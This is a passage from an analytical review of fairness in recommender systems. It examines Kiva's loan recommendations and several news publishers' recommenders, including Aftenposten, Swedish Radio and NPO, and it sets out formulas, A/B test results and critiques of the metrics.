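Smith and colleagues interviewed 23 employees from nine teams in five countries and sorted their ideas of fairness into four "logics" from Western ethical theory. Ranking loans by each logic would put different loans at the top of the page.

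| Logic | What counts as fair | Loans to rank first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-based | The most benefit to borrowers, or the least risk to lenders | High-impact loans, or low-risk loans |
| Contract-based | An equal chance for people excluded from finance | Underfunded or higher-risk loans |
| Character-based | Lenders judge who deserves a loan | Popular loans, or loans like the lender's earlier choices |
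| Duty-based | Kiva follows the rules it owes to each group | Depends on the rules |

Even people who share a logic can disagree about what it requires. Kiva has historically directed about 80 percent of its loans to women because women have less access to finance in much of the world. On Kiva's site, however, women's loans are more likely than men's to attract funding. Equal opportunity therefore favours women if judged by access to finance worldwide, but men if judged by funding on the site. A similar disagreement arises over loans to small business owners in the United States. Some lenders think $25 does more good in a poorer country, but one employee pointed out that many Americans also lack equal opportunities.

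Lenders differ over the character-based logic of judging who deserves a loan. Some are comfortable with it, but others find choosing between two people in need so unpleasant that they struggle to choose at all, and Kiva offers them automatic lending. On the question of duties, one employee rejected the idea that the market decides who gets funded and argued that Kiva is responsible for the outcome because it makes the rules and builds the algorithm.

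Smith and colleagues identify three tensions. The first is between impact and risk, since the loans that change lives most may go to people who are less likely to repay. One employee thought this conflict was exaggerated, because lenders can relend money that comes back. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a lender always relends the full amount, and each loan is either repaid in full, with probability p, or lost completely. The original $25 then funds an average of

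1 / (1 − p)

loans. That is 25 loans if p is 0.96 and 10 loans if p is 0.90, so each of the riskier loans would have to do 2.5 times as much good to match the safer ones. The argument assumes that the lender keeps relending. It also says nothing about borrowers who are never safe enough to be chosen.

The other two tensions are that equal opportunity can conflict with lenders' preferences and with Kiva's need to keep money flowing. If Kiva promotes unpopular loans too heavily, lenders may leave, and it will have less money to distribute to anyone. Employees disagreed about how heavily to promote these loans. One wondered whether promoting particular borrowers was fair or amounted to "playing God".

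### Re-ranking by region: a simulation

In 2018 Kiva had no recommender. Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, imagined one and asked how it could give every region a chance without annoying lenders who care about only one. Their method takes a list from an ordinary recommender and rebuilds it one loan at a time. At each step it adds the loan with the highest score:

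score(v) = P(v|u) + λ · τ_u · Σ_d P(d|u) · 1[v ∈ d] · Π_{i∈S} 1[i ∉ d]

The symbols mean the following:

- u is the lender, v is a candidate loan, d is a region, and S is the new list so far, with i standing for each loan already in it.
- P(v|u) is the recommender's estimate of how likely the lender is to want the loan.
- λ sets how much regional fairness counts for everyone.
- τ_u is this lender's tolerance for variety.
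- P(d|u) is the weight of region d, which is the same for all regions unless the designers change it.
- 1[v ∈ d] equals 1 if the loan is from region d and 0 otherwise.
- The product at the end equals 1 while the list has no loan from region d and drops to 0 once it has one.

For loans that each belong to one region, all this amounts to a bonus for the first loan from each region. The size of the bonus depends on the lender's history. If I(d|u) is the share of the lender's past lending that went to region d, then

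τ_u = −Σ_d I(d|u) · log I(d|u).

This is the entropy of the lender's choices. It is 0 for someone who has lent to only one region and highest for someone who has lent equally to all of them.

In an invented example, a site has four regions, each with a weight of 1/4, and λ is 0.8. An open lender has split past loans equally among the regions, so τ_u is 1.39 (using natural logarithms) and the bonus is 0.8 × 1.39 / 4 = 0.28. A focused lender has made 90 percent of loans in Africa and 10 percent in Asia, which gives a τ_u of 0.33 and a bonus of 0.07. The recommender predicts the same interest for both lenders, so any difference in their scores comes from the bonus. Every region is new at the first step, so each lender's bonus is the same for every loan, and the recommender picks the first African loan. The table shows the scores at the second step.

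| Loan | Predicted interest | Score for the open lender | Score for the focused lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa 1 | 0.80 | Already chosen | Already chosen |
| Africa 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Asia | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Oceania | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The open lender gets the Asian loan next, then the Eastern European one. The focused lender gets the second African loan, then the Asian one, the same as without the bonus. The lenders who get less accurate recommendations are mainly those whose history suggests they won't mind. The drawback is that a region's chances depend on how many open lenders visit the site.

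Liu and Burke tested the method on eight months of Kiva transactions. The data were extremely sparse, since a $200 loan can have at most eight lenders and then disappears from the site, so Liu and Burke merged loans that matched in the borrower's gender and country and in the loan's purpose, sector and approximate size. They kept only merged items with at least ten lenders, and lenders who had funded at least ten of these items. This left 9,999 of the original 178,788 lenders.

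The ordinary recommender's lists covered 34 percent of Kiva's eight regions on average, or fewer than three regions per list. When Liu and Burke allowed accuracy to fall by 5 percent, re-ranking raised coverage to between 69 and 70 percent, or more than five regions. They measured accuracy with nDCG, which gives more credit for placing relevant items near the top. A version that ignored lenders' tolerance and gave everyone the same bonus did almost as well.

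The gain in coverage is large relative to the loss of accuracy, but it is easy to overvalue. Oceania supplied 2 percent of the merged items and originally received only 0.2 percent of the recommendations, which looks unfair, but including one Oceania loan in every list of ten would give the region 10 percent of the places, five times its share of the supply. Liu and Burke planned to study versions that account for how many loans each region has. The simulation covered only the most active 6 percent or so of lenders, and it could not show whether anyone would have funded the promoted loans.

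### A row for neglected loans: the live test

By 2021 Kiva was recommending loans on a page with ten themed rows, such as loans from countries the lender had supported before. An algorithm chose and ordered the rows from about 20 candidates, based on how often people added loans from each to their basket. *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when Kiva added a row for loans that lenders were neglecting.

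Most loans reached their funding target within four days, but interest in the rest stayed low until shortly before they expired. To even out the waiting times, the team trained 30 models, one for each day of a loan's listing, to predict whether the loan would fail to reach its target that day. Each day, the system drew 100 loans at random, favouring those with a high predicted chance of failure, and showed the 20 highest-scoring ones in a row called "Spotlighted by Kiva".

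In a 20-day A/B test, the new Spotlight row appeared second on the page. The control group saw a row of loans to groups of borrowers in that position, which was a demanding comparison because the groups row was Kiva's second most successful. Logged-in users added loans from the Spotlight row 38 percent more often than the control group added loans from the groups row. Among visitors who weren't logged in, the difference was 126 percent. The team found no statistically significant change in the other rows, and Kiva made the Spotlight row a permanent option.

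Burke and colleagues conclude that fairness may require a smaller trade-off in practice than tests on past data suggest. The old page was apparently not on the Pareto frontier for lenders and neglected borrowers, since another page served both better. But the Spotlight row displaced loans to groups, and the researchers don't report what those borrowers lost or whether neglected loans reached their targets sooner, which was the original aim. Adding a loan to a basket is only a step towards funding it. Kiva's internal forecast that such promotion could fund 2,000 more loans a year was not tested.

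After the test, the row joined the pool that the layout algorithm chooses from. The row is meant to help unpopular loans, but its place now depends on how many people add loans from it.

The team chose a separate row partly because lenders could easily ignore it and the other rows would keep working as expected. Interviews with 30 students suggest that this kind of choice matters. *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (Sonboli, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which used Kiva as an example, found that very few participants had ever thought about fairness to the people behind the items. Many came to see it as important during the conversation, but several worried about manipulation and wanted the site to explain its fairness aims and let them choose between fair and purely personal recommendations.

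### Fairness aims that vote

The Spotlight row pursues only one of the many aims Kiva's staff had. *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2023) proposes SCRUF-D, a system that can handle several aims at once, each with its own definition of fairness. It also tracks recent results, so it can make up for a run of unfair lists when a suitable lender arrives. Because SCRUF-D re-ranks the output of an ordinary recommender, designers can add an aim or change its importance without retraining that recommender.

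Each aim has an "agent", a small program that measures how well the system has recently met that aim and can rank loans. When a lender arrives, an allocation rule selects which agents take part. A voting rule then combines their rankings with the recommender's, which represents the lender's tastes.

Aird, All and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, compared three allocation rules. One always picks the agent whose aim is furthest from its target. Another holds a lottery in which an agent's chance is proportional to

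unfairness × compatibility²,

where compatibility measures how receptive the lender is likely to be. Suppose an agent for neglected countries has an unfairness of 0.4 and a compatibility of 0.5, which gives 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. An agent for loan size has an unfairness of only 0.2 but a compatibility of 1, which gives 0.2. The loan-size agent is then twice as likely to take part, although its aim is closer to being met. The last rule lets every agent take part, with weights calculated in the same way.

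The choice of voting rule can matter as much as the votes. Suppose the recommender has three votes and ranks three loans A, B, C, while a fairness agent has two votes and ranks them B, C, A. The Borda rule gives two points per vote for first place and one for second:

- A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points.
- B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points.
- C gets 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 points.

B comes first. The Copeland rule instead compares the loans two at a time and ranks them by how many comparisons each wins. The recommender has a majority of the votes, so the loan it prefers wins every comparison. The final order is A, B, C, and the fairness agent has no influence. If the weights were reversed, the agent would decide the whole order, regardless of the lender's preferences.

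The experiment used two agents and 2017 data on 4,005 Kiva lenders. The country agent's target was for 20 percent of recommendations to come from the 16 countries whose loans had the lowest funding rates. The loan-size agent's target was 30 percent from a protected category that made up about 4 percent of loans. Copeland produced the fairest but least accurate lists, and a related rule, Ranked Pairs, came close to it. A method that adds points to protected loans, much like the weighted sum for songs and artists, preserved the most accuracy but achieved the least fairness. Borda fell in between, but the points method combined with the lottery was both more accurate and fairer than Borda.

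Some combinations worked badly. When all agents took part with small weights, the recommender tended to outvote them under Copeland and Ranked Pairs. Always choosing the agent furthest from its target meant that an agent with a hard-to-meet aim kept being chosen, even when arriving lenders were more receptive to the other aim. This problem was clearest in tests with synthetic lenders.

Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) later combined agents that used different definitions of fairness and tested them on several datasets. Designers still have to make the hardest choices before a voting rule can combine aims: which aims get an agent, which loans each agent protects, what its target is and how many votes the recommender has. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers made all of these choices. They gave the agent for protected loan sizes a target more than seven times those loans' share of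 the supply, and doubled its boost because the target was harder to reach.

Borrowers and partners do not vote in the system, so the language of voting can make it sound more democratic than it is. Aird, All and colleagues assume that one organisation builds all the agents, and so they do not worry about strategic voting. Their assumption also means that an aim nobody inside the organisation raises is not represented in the vote. They expected Kiva to need between five and ten agents, each of which would take work to define. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left SCRUF-D out of its comparison because the agents and voting would have needed to be designed and calibrated separately for each of four datasets. Ekstrand and colleagues note that the Kiva interviews identified general ideas of fairness, but that designers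 need further steps to turn them into a working system.

### Workshops on what to monitor

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues worked on one of those steps between December 2024 and June 2025. They held three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions, with nine Kiva employees from five departments. Participants discussed search results for a new lender and personalised emails to existing lenders. For each case, they chose the three most important fairness factors and described who would gain or lose from them.

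The researchers interpreted the discussions using organisational justice, a theory first developed to study how employers treat employees. It covers outcomes (distributive justice), decision-making (procedural justice) and the way people are treated and portrayed (interactional justice). Most fairness metrics for recommenders cover only outcomes.

| Kind of justice | Trade-offs the staff named | Examples of proposed indicators |
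|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Measured outcomes or people's sense of fairness | Funding rates by region and type of borrower; lender's risk against borrower's benefit; feedback on fairness |
| Procedural | Kiva's judgement or the market's; a broad or a focused choice of loans | Time left and amount requested; share of users who search instead of relying on recommendations |
| Interactional | Emotional appeal or less bias; helpful context or too much information | Borrower characteristics; emotion in photographs; depth and quality of information |

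The interactional concerns would be hard to express as an exposure target. A photograph helps a lender see the borrower as a person, but a large, clear picture of a smiling face also gives that borrower an advantage. Employees wanted to explain each borrower's circumstances, but Kiva had already made its borrower page collapsible because many lenders didn't read the details.

One participant suggested a procedure copied from farmers' markets that rotate vendors among the best stalls. Others were reluctant to decide for lenders which loans deserved attention. Another participant proposed asking lenders at the start whether they wanted to choose for themselves or have Kiva choose. Another worry was that personalisation would trap lenders in an echo chamber, although familiar loans might bring them back and so put more money into the system.

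The most popular indicators were lender conversion (how many visitors become lenders or return to lend again) and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly complete. Conversion is an odd measure of fairness because it could rise while the same regions remained underfunded. Participants argued that more lending helps more borrowers, which is probably true overall, but conversion would be informative only alongside the funding rates for different groups.

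Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues plan to put fairness indicators on a dashboard for Kiva's staff. They want it to give departments a common basis for discussion without requiring them to agree on a single definition of fairness. This avoids combining the indicators into one score too early. The dashboard is still only a proposal. Its indicators have no formulas or thresholds yet, and participants could not predict how improving one would affect the others.

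### Employees speaking for borrowers and lenders

No borrowers or lenders took part in the workshops, and the 2023 analysis also relied entirely on employees. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues give several reasons. Employees will use the dashboard and make the decisions, they know the trade-offs, and many work closely with a particular outside group. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers around the world would have raised problems of language, logistics and ethics. They also warn that an open feedback system could give too much influence to the people who have the most time or are most vocal.

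These are good reasons to start with employees when designing a tool for them, but weaker reasons to leave out the other stakeholders. Kiva regularly emails its lenders and could have invited them to take part without giving the researchers any names. Smith and colleagues had already conducted pilot interviews with one lender and one employee of a lending partner for a later study. Borrowers are harder to reach, but Kiva reports that 90 percent of them say their quality of life has improved, so someone already asks them questions. It would be a modest addition to ask how they want to appear on the site or which loans they think should come first.

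Substitutes can also be mistaken about the people they represent. Kiva's staff were describing other people's preferences, and even the Wikipedia organisers, who were describing their own, said they preferred experienced recruits but then invited beginners just as often. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees could offer only anecdotes and opinions about the effects on lenders, borrowers and partners. Yet their paper cites the interviews by Sonboli and colleagues as evidence of what lenders like, although the participants were students at a US university who were not required to have lent anything.

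An absent group's concerns may also be raised in one study and left out of the next. In 2023 one employee worried that a focus on repayment would favour partners that charge vulnerable borrowers high interest. Borrowers obviously care about the cost of a loan, but the indicators proposed in 2026 don't mention interest rates.

Providers can participate directly where they are easier to reach. In *Recommend Me?* (2024), by Smith, Satwani and colleagues, content creators and dating app users took part in four focus groups and helped design fairness metrics based on their own experience of unfair treatment.

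Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) went further in representing different roles. For *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, they held focus groups for Monasterium.net, a digital archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. They recruited 25 experts in five groups: archivists and other upstream stakeholders, providers, people who run the system, researchers and other consumers, and downstream users such as publishers. Participants disagreed about whether to represent all collections equally or highlight the best documents, much as Kiva must decide whether small regions deserve as much exposure as large ones. They largely rejected popularity as a guide, and one said that a document nobody had viewed for 150 years might be especially interesting to a researcher.

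The archive team proposed eight kinds of measurement, including how fairly recommendations represent the collections and whether recommended documents end up in published research. Like Kiva's indicators, these still need testing with a working system. The archive team could speak to each group directly more easily than would be possible at Kiva, because the participants were professionals with links to the archive. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts were underrepresented and that some participants had several roles, which made it hard to tell which group's values they were expressing.

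## News publishers: reader interest and editorial values

Newspaper editors routinely decide which stories deserve attention, a kind of decision that Kiva's employees were reluctant to make for lenders. Editors feature some stories prominently because they think people should know about them, even if few readers would have chosen them. A recommender trained on clicks does not take this judgement into account, and established publishers have been slower to adopt personalisation than news aggregators such as Google News.

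Readers want to find interesting articles quickly, while editors want important stories to reach many people. The business side needs subscriptions and advertising income. The wider public, including people who never visit the site, benefits when fellow citizens are well informed. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, describe how these aims conflict within a publisher. Pursuing article views can hinder long-term subscriber growth. Journalists, sales departments and data scientists watch different metrics. A paywall brings in money but shuts out some of the people journalists want to inform.

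Editorial and commercial aims sometimes align. Holzleitner and colleagues review a large test on a Japanese news app, where low-quality articles often attracted many clicks but fewer people read them to the end. When the app recommended only high-quality articles, the advertisements between them led to more sales.

### Turning editorial values into metrics

Holzleitner and colleagues tested a partly personalised front page at Aftenposten, Norway's largest printed newspaper, whose journalism reaches 700,000 people a day. Three of the six researchers work for Schibsted, Aftenposten's owner. The team chose one group of metrics to measure engagement and another to measure editorial values.

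The team used clicks and reading time to measure interest, and the publisher hopes that interested readers will keep their subscriptions. The team also counted views, meaning articles that appeared on a reader's screen. Views are harder to interpret because someone who scrolls a long way may be exploring or may be failing to find anything interesting.

For editorial values, the team measured topic diversity, coverage and popularity. Topic diversity represents broad access to information. The team measured how evenly views and clicks were spread over the newspaper's sections, using the Gini index:

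G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where n is the number of sections, xᵢ is the number of clicks (or views) in section i, and x̄ is the average per section. G is 0 when all sections get the same number and approaches 1 when one of many sections gets nearly everything. If there are two sections, with 30 clicks and 10 clicks, the average is 20 and the sum counts the difference of 20 twice, so G = 40 / (2 × 4 × 20) = 0.25.

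Coverage is the share of displayed articles that get at least one click, and represents how broadly readers are informed. The popularity metrics measure how concentrated views and clicks are on a few articles. The team wanted this concentration to fall because popularity can reinforce itself, as it can with Kiva's loans.

Scholars of law and journalism mean much more than this by diversity. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) sort their proposals into five kinds:

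- **Topics:** subjects that are new to the reader, or enough depth on a few subjects to make the reader an expert.
- **Viewpoints:** opinions from across the political spectrum and from different social groups.
- **Style:** impartial or partisan writing, and respectful or hostile treatment of opponents.
- **Format:** text, audio or video, and simple explainers or long background articles.
- **Users:** whether the system also serves minorities, disabled people and local communities well.

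The right mix of news depends on what one thinks democracy needs. People who see democracy as reasoned debate want impartial articles, while those who see it as a contest want open conflict between sides that don't treat each other as enemies. Technical research usually measures diversity only by checking that the items in a list aren't too similar. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) cites an experiment with two richer measures, one for writing style and one for minority voices. The experiment found limited effects on users, who had little interest in extreme versions.

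### What Aftenposten's editors kept under their control

Aftenposten's front page is one long feed. Editors place the first four articles by hand, and another three or four at varying positions to serve the newspaper's journalistic mission. An algorithm fills as much as 90 percent of the remaining places, choosing only from a pool that editors put together. Internal rules guarantee a minimum number of certain kinds of article, such as opinion pieces, and limit how long articles from some sections stay in the pool. Journalists and data scientists write the placement rules together, and editors can override those rules.

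Before the experiment, the algorithm showed everyone the same order. It gave each article three scores from 0 to 100:

- popularity, based on recent clicks (50 percent of the total)
- recency, based on publication time and on a news value that journalists set when they publish (25 percent)
- performance, based on the article's click-through rate on the front page (25 percent).

The personalised version added a fourth score for the article's likely relevance to the individual reader. This score counted for 20 percent, and the other weights shrank in proportion. The new rule was therefore

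new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × personal relevance.

Suppose a major story has an old score of 80 and a personal relevance of 10 for one reader. Its new score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66. A magazine feature with an old score of 62 and a relevance of 95 gets 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 95 = 68.6, so this reader sees it first. Relevance can add at most 20 points to the new score, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 25 points in the old score (0.8 × 25 = 20).

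The system estimated relevance using matrix factorisation, which describes each reader and article by a set of numbers learned from past clicks. Readers with similar histories get similar predictions. The system retrained the model every three hours on subscribers' clicks from the previous 21 days, using only articles with at least 100 clicks. It therefore relied on the other three scores to recommend new articles.

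A data analyst, a product manager, a deputy manager from the news desk and the developers set the weights in Schibsted's recommender by judgement and regularly reviewed the results with the newsroom. They capped personal relevance at 20 percent because a higher weight might make readers miss important news outside their usual interests.

### The A/B test

The test ran on mobile devices for 34 days, from 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024. The team randomly assigned about 58,000 paying subscribers, in equal groups, to the old or the personalised ranking. It then dropped data from the first and last days, from suspected bots and from people who had subscribed for less than two months, which left about 56,000 readers and 1,621 articles. The team also excluded articles that editors had placed by hand and articles that nobody clicked.

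| Metric | Old ranking | Personalised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate (clicks divided by views) | 52.4% | 60.1% | +14.6% |
| Cancelled clicks (under 10% read, or 5 seconds or less) | 1.5% | 1.5% | None |
| Views per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 | −11.7% |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 | +1.2% |
| Share of article read per click | 48.9% | 48.8% | −0.2% |
| Time per click | 103.4 s | 105.1 s | +1.7% |
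| Gini index of views across sections | 0.650 | 0.615 | −5.4% |
| Gini index of clicks across sections | 0.552 | 0.542 | −1.8% |
| Daily coverage | 90.2% | 93.8% | +4.0% |
| Views per displayed article, whole test | 421 | 353 | −16.1% |
| Views per displayed article, daily | 142 | 72 | −49.3% |
| Clicks per clicked article, whole test | 222 | 213 | −4.2% |
| Clicks per clicked article, daily | 82 | 46 | −44.0% |
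| Share of clicks on popular articles, whole test | 87.6% | 84.0% | −4.1% |
| Share of clicks on popular articles, daily | 85.6% | 81.5% | −4.8% |

Aftenposten then put the personalised ranking into production.

The headline result, a 14.6 percent rise in click-through rate, overstates the change in reading. Readers clicked only 1.2 percent more often. Most of the rise came from readers scrolling less, so they were shown fewer articles. Holzleitner and colleagues take this as a sign that people found interesting articles with less effort, which is plausible because readers abandoned articles no more often than before. Multiplying clicks by time per click gives about 20.9 minutes of reading per person over the whole test, compared with 20.3 minutes under the old ranking.

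The click-through rate rose by 10 percent among the least active readers, 13 percent among the middle group and 21 percent among the most active. The most active readers also cut their scrolling the most, by 19 percent.

The number of views is suspiciously low. An average of 22 views in 32 days is less than one automatically placed article a day, on a feed that people scroll through. The click-through rate, above 50 percent, is also far higher than the 1 to 1.4 percent that an earlier test found for recommendations on Forbes.com. Leaving out articles that nobody clicked can't be the main reason for the high rate, because Holzleitner and colleagues say that including them would lower it only slightly. The data probably miss many views. If views are missing equally from both groups, the comparison still holds, but the rates themselves mean little.

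### More variety, but less politics

The personalised ranking displayed an average of 245 different articles a day to its group, while the old one displayed 142. The difference was much smaller over the whole month. Dividing total views by views per article gives about 1,590 articles for the personalised ranking and 1,520 for the old one. The personalised ranking therefore displayed each article on about five days on average, instead of three. An investigation that took months to report may be worth displaying for longer, but an old news report may not be. None of the metrics measured how old the articles were.

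The longer display time also explains why views per article fell by half when measured daily but by only 16 percent over the whole test. The 16 percent figure overstates the change in popularity because total views fell by 12 percent, which would have lowered the average even if the system had shown the same articles. The share of clicks on popular articles is better evidence, and it fell by 3.6 percentage points. Coverage over the whole test was around 99 percent in both groups, but this was almost guaranteed once the team had removed articles without clicks.

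Views were more evenly spread across sections, but the Gini index doesn't show which sections gained or lost them. Politics was the ninth most viewed section under the old ranking. Under the personalised one, it dropped out of the top ten and football entered. Oslo news fell from third to eighth, while the debate section rose from eighth to sixth. An editor who cares about informed voters might welcome more debate but would almost certainly care whether readers viewed politics or football.

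The index also describes the whole group, not individual readers. If two readers each click on five articles about politics and five about sport, the total is ten for each topic. If one clicks on ten articles about politics and the other on ten about sport, the totals are the same, and so is the Gini index. The result therefore can't show whether individual readers saw a wider or narrower range of topics, which is the concern about filter bubbles.

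### Whether engagement and editorial values conflicted

Engagement and editorial values improved together on the metrics the team chose. Like Kiva's old loan page, the old ranking was apparently not on the Pareto frontier, probably because popularity and click-through rate made up 75 percent of its score. That pushed everyone towards the same widely read articles, and adding personal relevance led some readers to others. The test compared two algorithms that both rely heavily on clicks, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a page arranged entirely by editors. The team also tried only one weight for personal relevance, and a higher one might have brought back the conflict between engagement and editorial values.

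The team may also have missed a conflict, because its analysis left out the articles that editors had placed further down to serve the newspaper's mission. Readers who scrolled less may have missed some of these articles. In a 2010 Google News test that Holzleitner and colleagues review, better recommendations apparently drew readers away from other parts of the page. The recommendations got 30 percent more clicks, but clicks on the site as a whole didn't rise.

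No major news event occurred during the month of the test. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek cite a study of the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, whose recommender increased the amount of soft news people read during an election. Readers' knowledge of public affairs matters most at such times, and the Aftenposten team didn't measure that knowledge. It also didn't measure whether subscribers stayed longer, so the business benefit is unproven. The test did not include non-subscribers, who are more likely to meet the paywall.

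Some evidence suggests that recommenders can serve editorial aims without becoming much less accurate. In a ten-day test with about 1,100 readers of a Dutch financial newspaper, a recommender that favoured newer articles also gave more varied recommendations, with no significant loss of accuracy. A modest loss could easily go undetected in a test this small.

### What a new news service could reuse

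Aftenposten could build on its own click records and an existing front page, but a team that starts from nothing depends more on published research. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how much that research helped in building POPROX, a research platform that has emailed personalised selections of Associated Press articles to subscribers every day since January 2025.

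| Need | What earlier research offered | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Predict interest in new articles | A usable model (NRMS) and a public dataset (MIND) | Trained the model on MIND and applied it to Associated Press headlines |
| Use data on topics, people and places | Few suitable models, many of which can't handle articles they haven't seen before | Left much of the data unused |
| Let readers state their interests | No news study they could find that used such statements for ranking | Asked readers to rate 14 topics and built a workaround |
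| Combine editors' choices with personalisation | General ideas, but little on common layouts such as "Top News" followed by "For You" | Sent one personalised list |
| Follow readers' satisfaction over time | Little or no published work on repeated surveys | Sent a short weekly survey, which very few people answered |

NRMS turns each headline into a set of numbers and combines the headlines a reader has clicked into another set. The closer the two sets match, the higher the article ranks. Because the model needs only a headline, it can rank an article that has just been published. But a single set of numbers may poorly describe someone with several unrelated interests, and the model had no way to take in stated preferences. The team worked around this by treating each topic's description as a headline, scoring articles separately for interest and disinterest, and subtracting the disinterest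 score from the interest score.

Techniques for fairness and diversity were also hard to combine, because many of them reorder the same list for different purposes. There were few accepted tests of how well a newsletter follows stated preferences, so the team largely judged the results by reading them, which they call "taste-testing".

Part of the problem is the data researchers use. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek found 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, and 98 of them used MIND, a dataset of six weeks of clicks on Microsoft's news site in 2019. Only 30 percent of its articles are news, and it has no labels for viewpoint or style. Researchers can use it to check whether a system predicts clicks, but not whether it recommends articles of public value. Even a 2024 competition that encouraged entrants to consider editorial values chose its winner by how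 well the system predicted clicks.

### Three ways to score public value

A recommender can only give weight to public value if someone first judges which items have it. Swedish Radio, the national public broadcaster, asks its journalists. Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, describes three ratings that an editor gives each news clip before publication:

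- **News value:** light, standard, large or extraordinary.
- **Public service value:** higher if the clip covers a neglected community, includes the people affected, comes from the scene, conveys strong emotion, uses sound well or grew out of contact with listeners.
- **Life span:** short for a traffic report, for example, and long for an investigation.

The system converts these ratings into a score that starts falling as soon as the clip is published. In Zachrison's example, a significant story starts at the top of the list with 25 points, but a couple of hours later a new, average story overtakes it. In September 2020, local newsrooms began letting the algorithm order their websites and playlists.

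Local news desks decide what counts as valuable, within categories set by the broadcaster. Zachrison, who led digital news development at the broadcaster, argues that the desks know their audience best and that leaving the decision to them reduces the risk of a big-city bias. At first the desks rated most clips "standard", which gave the algorithm little to sort by. Some of the criteria, such as strong emotion, also seem to reflect what makes good radio more than what is important to the public.

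In The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024), Zachrison reports that in an analysis of 32,600 clips, those rated high in news value and public service value had 30 to 40 percent more listeners. This doesn't show that the ratings increased listening, because the algorithm gives highly rated clips better positions and big stories attract listeners anyway.

There is better evidence of an effect on the journalists. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on fieldwork at Swedish Radio between 2018 and 2023, concludes that the rating categories changed the organisation more than the automatic sorting did. Reporters spent less time at their desks and recorded more sound on location because the ratings rewarded this. Managers also used the data to monitor and steer the work. An earlier study, *Managing Public Service*, also found that the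 project served to collect data about journalists' activities. Editors have a reason to rate generously if the ratings affect how managers see their newsroom, although the many early "standard" ratings suggest that they didn't rate generously at first.

European public broadcasters have since tried a variant with less manual labelling. According to YEP News, the broadcasters' shared Public Service Algorithm uses a large language model to find articles with qualities such as in-depth analysis or rarely heard voices, and editors can then highlight those articles.

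According to Meese and Herbertson, the Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses a mobile app to poll thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched. It turns the answers into a score and uses this as one weight in its recommender. This lets viewers decide what is valuable, but people who avoided a programme or never came across it have no say in its score. NPO's quarterly bulletin, *Kwartaalblik* (2025), reports audience scores of 8.2 for public value and 8.6 for quality. These scores show that viewers like what they watch, but not whether the weighting changed what anyone watched.

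Meese and Herbertson want to ask a representative sample of the public, including people who would not have chosen the articles. They call the result "civic ground truth" and plan to produce it in Australia as follows:

1. Collect every article published on the popular site News.com.au over one month.
2. Describe each headline automatically, for example by how emotional or surprising it is and how often people look up the names in it on Wikipedia.
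3. Group similar articles and draw a sample from every group.
4. Ask a nationally representative panel to rate sampled articles for personal interest, public interest and particular aspects of public value.
5. Train a model on the ratings to predict scores for articles that nobody has rated, and use these to reorder recommendations.

Members of the public do the rating, but the researchers first explain the public interest to them, using a scale that draws partly on Australian legislation. The researchers had not yet run the survey when they published the method, so there is no evidence of its effect. The prediction step looks weakest, because a headline's tone and the fame of the people in it are weak indicators of whether the article exposes corruption or repeats a press release.

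| | Swedish Radio | NPO | Civic ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Local news editors | People who watched the programme | A representative sample of the public |
| When | Before publication | After viewing | In a separate survey |
| Main weakness | Editors rate their own newsroom's work | Non-viewers have no say | Scores for most articles are predictions from headlines |
| Evidence of effect | Changes in reporters' work; a correlation with listening | Favourable audience ratings, but no comparison | None yet |

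Meese and Herbertson expect some respondents to rate a story as important to society but uninteresting to themselves. Reader interest and public value can therefore conflict within one person. A survey can measure that conflict, but it can't determine how often to recommend such a story. The researchers propose several sets of weights for groups with different civic priorities, so that the majority's view doesn't override everyone else's.

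### Editors' taste and readers' clicks

Ranking by clicks also imposes a choice, which is the common reply to the concern that these methods let editors or researchers impose their taste on people who wanted to read something else. *Recommenders with values*, by a team at the BBC, calls recommendations "in effect editorial choices at scale". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform Educate Entertain...and Recommend* (2022) adds that producers and editors have always decided what to make prominent, sometimes without saying so.

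Clicks are not a neutral measure of reader interest. They partly reflect where an article stood on the page, and at Aftenposten, people decided that popularity should count for half of the old score. But this doesn't show that editors choose better. A click at least records something the reader did, whereas readers have no way to overrule an editor's rating. Swedish Radio acknowledges that editors have blind spots when it raises concerns about big-city bias. Asking the public reduces this problem, but someone still has to write the questions and decide how much the answers count.

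The objection is weaker when readers can see what the editors are doing. Every Aftenposten reader gets the same four articles at the top of the page and can scroll past them. The pool of eligible articles and the news value that journalists assign also influence the page, but readers can't see either. Publishers could at least label which articles their editors placed and which the algorithm picked for each reader, as sites with separate "Top News" and "For You" sections already do.

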